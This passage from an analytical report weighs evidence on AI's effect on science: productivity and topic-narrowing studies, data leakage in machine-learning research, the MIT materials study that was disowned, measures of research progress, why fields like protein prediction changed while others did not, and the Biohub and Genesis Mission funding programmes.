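These differences could arise partly because productive scientists are more likely to try AI. There is also a purely statistical reason. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to publish one. Suppose every paper has a 1% chance of involving AI, whoever writes it, and that half of scientists write 5 papers in their careers and the other half write 50. About 5% of the first group and 39% of the second would then count as AI users. The users would average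 45 papers and everyone else about 22, even though AI had made nobody more productive.

Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. This makes it more likely that AI contributes to the advantage, but scientists with similar early records can still differ in ambition, funding, programming skill or access to data. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

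They also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They used a second language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that scientists use AI where data are plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding were almost unrelated to how much its researchers used AI.

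The 4.63% that they describe as a contraction of science's focus is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a fall over time. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI papers replaced more varied work. AI papers may also look more alike than their subjects are, because they share phrases such as "neural network".

Individual AI papers seem to be more creative than average. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared AI papers with others in a sample of more than a million papers from 2004 to 2024. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, measured as a combination of novelty and citations. That is a large difference, since only 10% of all papers can be in that group. Papers that applied existing AI models did best at combining knowledge in unusual ways, while those that adapted a model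 to a scientific problem introduced more new terms.

The two studies are compatible, because many papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still cover the same few subjects. However, the creativity measure includes citations, and AI papers attract more of them anyway. Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health written with AI's help were more likely to win funding but differed less from earlier research.

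### Data leakage

Some published AI results make the methods behind them look much better than they are, because of a mistake called data leakage. It occurs when a model has access to information about the test answers that it would not have in real use.

Suppose researchers record the brain activity of five people with an illness and five healthy people, and cut each recording into 100 pieces. They shuffle all 1,000 pieces, train a network on 900 and test it on the rest. The training set then includes pieces from every person in the test set. The network can learn to match each piece to a person, and each person to a diagnosis, so it can score almost 100% even if the illness does not affect brain activity. In that case, it would do no better than chance on an eleventh person. To prevent this, the researchers need to put all of each person's pieces in either the training set or the test set.

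Leakage can also come from a model's inputs. In one case, researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether each patient took drugs to treat it.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews by specialists who looked for such mistakes in their own fields. The reviews found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran civil war prediction studies and corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantially better. Proper comparisons in fluid simulation, where the baselines had been weak, also removed most of machine learning's advantage.

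By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers affected by leakage in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The list cannot give an error rate for science as a whole, because it includes only fields where somebody looked for leakage and found it. It probably also misses many cases, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

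A more recent review shows how much leakage can raise a score. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. Of the 119 tests in those papers, 74 had leakage, 25 did not, and the other 20 were described too vaguely to tell. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. In Racz and Csukly's own tests on recordings from 28 people, one method's accuracy fell from 97.5% with leakage to 64.7% when they split the data by person. A newer foundation model for brain recordings also lost an average of 22.5 points across three datasets.

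In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% after the same correction. They found that the share of studies using methods with a high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. In response to such errors, 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist from Princeton University.

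Leakage also distorts measures of AI's effect on science. A paper with leakage still counts as an AI paper, and other scientists may cite it for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the error. Inflated scores can also end up in reviews that pool many studies, as van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*. Blind tests such as CASP are much less vulnerable to leakage.

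### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a paper seemed to provide the direct evidence that surveys and citation counts cannot, because it appeared to follow discoveries from idea to product. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, described what happened when a large American company gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. According to a summary on Slashdot, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%.

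A witness cited the paper in testimony to the US Congress that same month. The Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank referred to it in March and April 2025, according to Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. By then MIT had begun a confidential review.

Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, report how the doubts arose. In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had praised the work. Elkan found it odd that a company would keep such a valuable tool secret, and he knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M. Both companies later told The Wall Street Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. The number of teams the scientists worked in also differed between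 early drafts, from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September.

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them. Acemoglu and Autor advised people not to rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

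AI may still speed up materials research, but the best-known figures for how much it helps inside a company are no longer usable. Any forecast that used them needs another basis.

### Measures that could show a turning point

Economists often define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. If crop yields grow by 2% a year with 100 researchers, and still grow by 2% a year with 200, productivity has halved. Codreanu and colleagues mention concerns that research productivity has been falling because new ideas are getting harder to find. If AI has changed science as a whole, research productivity should have begun to rise.

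A change in a few fields could be hard to see in such totals. Even if every AI paper in the natural sciences were worth two ordinary papers, their 6.8% share in 2025 would raise the total value of research by only 6.8%. Each available measure also takes time to respond. The lags below are rough estimates, counted from the end of the research.

| Measure | Possible sign of a turning point | Lag | Main weakness |
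|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a confirmed result | Similar projects finish sooner | Almost none | Few fields record when projects start |
| Papers | More per researcher | Months to 2 years | AI makes papers easier to write |
| Patents | More per researcher | 18 months or more | Many never lead to a product |
| Citations | More papers with lasting influence | 3 to 10 years | Fashionable subjects attract more |
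| Disruptive findings | More work that replaces older work | 5 years or more | Depends on citation habits |

The number of papers responds fairly quickly, but it is becoming less useful as AI makes papers easier to produce. Citations are a better indicator of a paper's value. Ding and colleagues count them over 3 and 10 years, so the equivalent counts for OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics papers would be available in 2029 and 2036.

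A common way to identify disruptive findings is to check whether later papers cite a new paper without citing the older work it was based on:

disruption = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing both) ÷ (papers citing either or both)

If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the older work, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. A score near 1 means the new work has largely replaced the older work. A lasting rise in the number of high scores would be good evidence of a turning point, but it would take years to appear. AI writing assistants could also affect the scores by changing which papers scientists cite.

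The time to a confirmed result is probably the best early measure, because writing more papers alone cannot improve it. Its weakness is that projects can be slow, and a drug that enters development now may not finish its trials until the 2030s. Mathematics already has a similar measure, the number of major open problems solved each year, which rose sharply in 2026. In laboratory sciences, researchers could record when they propose each hypothesis and when someone confirms or rejects it. Codreanu and colleagues call their study a first snapshot. If later rounds collected these dates, they could show whether laboratories are working through the backlog or falling further behind.

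## Why some fields changed and others did not

Machine learning changed protein structure prediction within a few years but has hardly changed fluid simulation, even though engineers can generate as much training data as they like. Different researchers have blamed the lack of change in some fields on scarce data, slow experiments, academic incentives or the nature of the problems. Each explanation fits several fields but fails in at least one. American funders are now acting mainly on the belief that data are scarce, and have pledged more than a billion dollars to collect them for biology alone.

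### Data that fit together

The most popular explanation is that protein researchers had the right data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that the Protein Data Bank dates from 1971. Crystallographers then spent decades standardising how they report their measurements. If this is right, a field should change soon after it has a large, consistent dataset, and better neural networks should achieve little without one.

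Neuroscience is the usual contrast. A former director of an international body for neuroscience data standards explains the field's difficulties in The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together*. Researchers measure the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane with a fine glass pipette filled with a salt solution. An extra voltage arises where this solution meets the fluid around the cell, and it shifts the reading by 10 to 15 millivolts. Some laboratories correct for the shift, others don't, and many don't report in their papers which they did. The channels that make a cell fire respond to a narrow range of voltages, so a model built on uncorrected readings can mispredict when the cell fires. Dozens of other details, such as temperature and the type of electrode, cause similar problems.

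More recordings would not necessarily help. Suppose one laboratory records only healthy cells and corrects its readings, while another records only diseased cells and does not. A difference of 12 millivolts between the two groups could come from the disease or from the missing correction, and more recordings from the same laboratories would not show which. A large network can learn to allow for differences between laboratories, but only if those differences are recorded in the data and the experiments overlap. About ten years ago, Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues allowed for differences in method across thousands of published reports. This raised their accuracy in matching new recordings to known neuron types from 48% to 81%.

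At a panel in July 2026, Lei Bo of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave much the same reason why neuroscience has no AlphaFold. According to iFeng's *四位科学家WAIC共识* (2026), Lei said that laboratories use different instruments and standards, and that scientists can draw opposite conclusions from the same dataset. Lei's group is therefore converting recordings of people, monkeys and mice from more than twenty public platforms into a common format before it builds larger models. *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science* (2025) calls neuroscience largely a "cottage industry", in which laboratories often write their own software and procedures for one specific problem.

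Neuroscience has had some success where groups agreed on methods first. The MICrONS consortium spent about five years coordinating measurements of the activity and wiring of the mouse visual cortex. The consortium's neural network, trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons, can predict responses in new mice and to new stimuli. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts human brain scans from what people see, hear and read. It was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans of about 720 people, which the essay in The Transmitter says was possible largely because of a shared file format. The essay's writer founded a company that develops a data-management platform, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation. The two examples support it, though.

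Fluid simulation is the clearest evidence that plentiful, consistent data is not enough. A solver can generate as many consistent examples as the computing budget allows, yet neural operators have not clearly outperformed conventional solvers. The type of data also matters. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) argues that adding more of the same type of data brings diminishing returns, and that models learn more from complementary kinds of measurement. Similarly, in virtual cell modeling, profiles of undisturbed cells helped much less than measured responses to knockdowns.

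### How quickly a result can be checked

Cao Yuan, a former Google DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, thinks verification is the main bottleneck. In an interview summarised in Huxiu's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026), he says a problem suits AI only if a computer can work on it, researchers can model it cleanly, and somebody can check an answer quickly. Programmers find out within seconds whether their code runs, but a single fusion experiment can cost so much that nobody wants to proceed by trial and error.

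Quick checks identify good proposals and provide training data for the next version of the model, as in the reinforcement learning that made language models good at mathematics. This explanation implies that programming and mathematics should change first, sciences with fast experiments next, and medicine last, and that faster laboratories would speed up discovery even if the models stayed the same. Cao imagines a laboratory that returns a result every minute, where even a crude method could succeed by repeatedly proposing, testing and retraining.

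The A-Lab's robots averaged one recipe every 69 minutes, which is very fast for solid-state chemistry, and a drug trial like rentosertib's takes far longer. A model can propose thousands of candidates in that time, so the speed of experiments now limits progress in these fields. This would also explain the backlog of untested hypotheses that scientists report.

Robots are one possible remedy. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed thousands of protein recipes, and the robots tested them and sent back the results. Cao considers this one of the most convincing demonstrations so far, but says robots are still too slow and imprecise. Another remedy is to choose experiments better, so that one or two provide as much information as ten. IFP warns that automation suits experiments that vary known conditions step by step, whereas many great discoveries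 came from following up an unexpected result.

Fast verification does not easily explain why protein science changed well before mathematics, since measuring a protein's structure is slow. One possible reason is that the Protein Data Bank already held structures that laboratories had checked, so DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2 without waiting for new experiments. The data and verification explanations then partly overlap, because a field needs many confirmed answers, whether they accumulate over years or can be produced quickly.

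Conventional solvers still compete well with machine learning on the equations of physics, even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution by putting it into the equation. Quick checking probably helps a new method only where the old methods leave a lot of room for improvement.

### Incentives and divided communities

Channing and Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argue that much of the shortage of data and standards results from how scientists organise and reward their work (*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, 2025). They say that universities undervalue datasets in hiring and promotion, although a good dataset can be useful for decades and most new models are soon out of date. Preparing datasets is also slow. In one project, researchers spent 329.5 hours over six months harmonising nine files from a cancer imaging archive, and found only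 41 fields that appeared in three or more of them.

They also write that laboratory scientists mostly want to understand a mechanism and confirm it by experiment, while machine-learning researchers want accurate predictions. For example, a network might predict rainfall very well by learning the usual seasons, then fail when the climate shifts. Access to computers is another source of division. In a survey by *Nature*, 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower, and only 10% had access to state-of-the-art hardware.

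Channing and Ghosh cite CASP as a model of good organisation. It is a contest that defined one problem that mattered to many researchers and kept testing progress on it. They want similar contests for other calculations that many sciences depend on, such as density functional theory and equation solving. If they are right, a field should start to change once it sets up such contests and rewards people for producing data.

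Virtual cells count against this prediction, because the field has a popular contest with hidden answers but still no clear win. Mathematics changed without any reform of its incentives. Channing and Ghosh wrote in 2025 that waiting for an "AI scientist" would delay progress that existing methods could already make, but a year later general models were solving major open problems. Their argument holds up better for sciences that need laboratories. Even there, it is hard to test whether institutions are the main barrier, because one can trace almost any shortage to somebody's incentives.

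### One answer or many

Some problems may be easier to learn. Hudson (2026), in *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem*, describes protein folding as a bounded problem with unusually clean and deep data, and notes that it was never the slowest step in drug development. A typical protein in the Protein Data Bank has one main shape, so a prediction has one right answer. Whether a drug works depends on the patient, the dose and many other factors, and much of the underlying biology is unknown. Hudson quotes Eli Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, who estimates that people understand perhaps 10% to 15% of human biology.

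The brain is an extreme case. The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* points out that brain activity depends on context and a lifetime of experience, and that researchers record it in many species during many tasks. A pattern found in one carefully controlled experiment may therefore not appear in another.

Such problems also tend to have too few examples for the number of variables. Channing and Ghosh describe a typical cancer study with 10,000 genes and 100 patients. If none of the genes were related to the disease, about 500 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. With proteins, the same physical forces act in every structure, so what a network learns from one can help with others.

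If this explanation is right, programs should also do well on problems with one stable answer, and badly on others, within a single field. AlphaFold's trouble with proteins that change shape fits this. According to IFP, AlphaFold also gives no insight into how the "floppy" regions of proteins interact with other molecules.

Weather fits less well. Small differences in the atmosphere today can produce very different weather next week, yet machine learning models have outperformed physics-based ones, partly by predicting a range of outcomes instead of one. The meaning of a sentence also depends heavily on context, and language models can handle that. Context is probably a serious obstacle mainly where the data don't record it, as with most brain recordings. If so, better data would remove part of the difficulty.

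### Specialist models and the "bitter lesson"

IFP wants funders to pay for new datasets and for specialist models trained on them, which it calls "natural law models". These models learn from measurements or physical simulations, while language models learn mostly from text. Designers of natural law models often match parts of the network to parts of the physical process. Building one requires data, computing power and people who understand both machine learning and the science. The computing is sometimes cheap. IFP estimates that the final training run would have cost about $10 million for Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, but probably closer to $10,000 for GenCast.

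The remaining data are harder to get because existing models have already used most of the convenient datasets. According to IFP, neuroscientists still lack the tools to record brain activity in enough detail, and cell biologists struggle to follow many kinds of molecule in one cell over time. For materials such as semiconductors, the main obstacle is making them, which can take years.

Other researchers expect general-purpose models to overtake the specialist ones. They cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 blog post by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that building researchers' own knowledge of a subject into a program helps straight away, but the benefit stays roughly fixed, while general methods keep improving as computing power grows and eventually perform better.

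Suppose a specialist program starts 20 points ahead and gains 1 point each time the available computation doubles, while a general program gains 5. The general program catches up after five doublings. That takes ten years if computation doubles every two years, but only about a year and a half at the pace OpenAI estimated for leading systems after 2012. AlexNet is a good example of a general program overtaking specialist ones, because it learned from pixels the features that rival teams had designed by hand.

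People draw two conclusions from this argument. The essay on the brain's complexity calls for large models trained on recordings from many species, brain regions and tasks, in place of small models for single experiments. According to the essay, there is no reason why brain data should be an exception to the lesson. It also calls for large shared archives and more data collection, so in practice its recommendations overlap with IFP's on much of the spending. The stronger conclusion is that language models will make specialist scientific models unnecessary.

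IFP replies that specialist models are useful now and that general models will need the same scientific data. This is a strong argument for collecting data, but a weaker one for designing a new kind of network for every field, since those designs could lose their value if general models turn out to work better.

The evidence so far favours each side in different fields. General models transformed mathematics, where a computer can produce and check training examples without a laboratory. They still perform much worse than specialised programs on the hardest protein structures, and Claude designed its protein binders by running such programs. More computation cannot supply missing measurements. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* similarly concludes that off-the-shelf language models will not be enough for the US government's research goals.

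Specialist models can make accurate predictions without learning the underlying law. Channing and Ghosh reproduce a result in which a network accurately predicted the paths of planets but learned forces that did not match Newton's. IFP concedes that "natural law models" may learn useful approximations rather than the laws themselves.

General and specialist models can also work together. Cao compares a general model that runs a project and calls on specialist models to a laboratory head who consults experts. Xu Nan's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has instead combined text, molecules, crystals, proteins and spectra in a single model, ScienceOne Omni, along with eight million examples of scientific reasoning. According to iFeng, the model cut the time needed to design a new catalyst from months to about 30 minutes and found a candidate that was 38% more active. If models like this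 start to match specialist programs in blind tests, the choice between general and specialist models will matter much less.

### What funders are paying for

The largest new programme follows the data explanation. On 7 October 2026 Biohub, a research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, announced an alliance with the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several companies. They plan to build an open collection of data for training virtual cells. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) puts the total at $1.8 billion:

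| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million |
| Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years |
| NIH | Datasets and other resources from more than $500 million of earlier federal spending |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million between them |

The $1.8 billion total includes money already spent on NIH's datasets. Without that money, the total is about $1.3 billion, and Biohub (2026) had already announced its $500 million share in April. Of that share, $400 million is for new technology, such as microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue, and $100 million is for research elsewhere.

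According to NIH (2026), training these models will require measurements of how cells respond to interventions in many more cell types and conditions than anyone has studied. The virtual cell contests suggest this is the right kind of data to collect. Keeping companies involved in an open project may be harder. "We have to have some incentive for commercial players," Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, says in Constantin (2026), *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*.

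The Department of Energy's share is part of the Genesis Mission, a national programme that the White House launched in November 2025. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year (*Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). One of the department's 26 challenges is to cut the time needed to develop a material from decades to months.

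In July the Department of Energy selected the first 278 projects, involving 342 institutions. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists the largest as a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department made 12 larger second-phase awards worth $159 million in total, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold. This will be a useful test of the data explanation, because RNA prediction has lagged behind protein prediction and has far fewer known structures to learn from.

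Other Genesis projects try to speed up experiments. Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026) describes OPAL, which combines robotic laboratories with standardised data sharing. The OPAL team plans to build foundation models for biology that could eventually direct AI agents running their own investigations.

According to some reports, the department is paying for Genesis with money meant for other research. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, disputes this in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If the reports are right, funding the programme could mean cutting some of the laboratory work that produces new data.

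NIH's branch of the programme has a target that will be especially hard to meet. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) promises that within ten years it will halve the time a discovery takes to reach patients. It cites more than $1.2 billion in related funding for 2026 and 2027, though much of this seems to be for work that NIH was already supporting. For a drug that takes 15 years to develop, meeting the target would save seven and a half years, far more than Insilico's faster early research saves. Most of the rest would have to come from clinical trials and approval, which better training data would do little to shorten.
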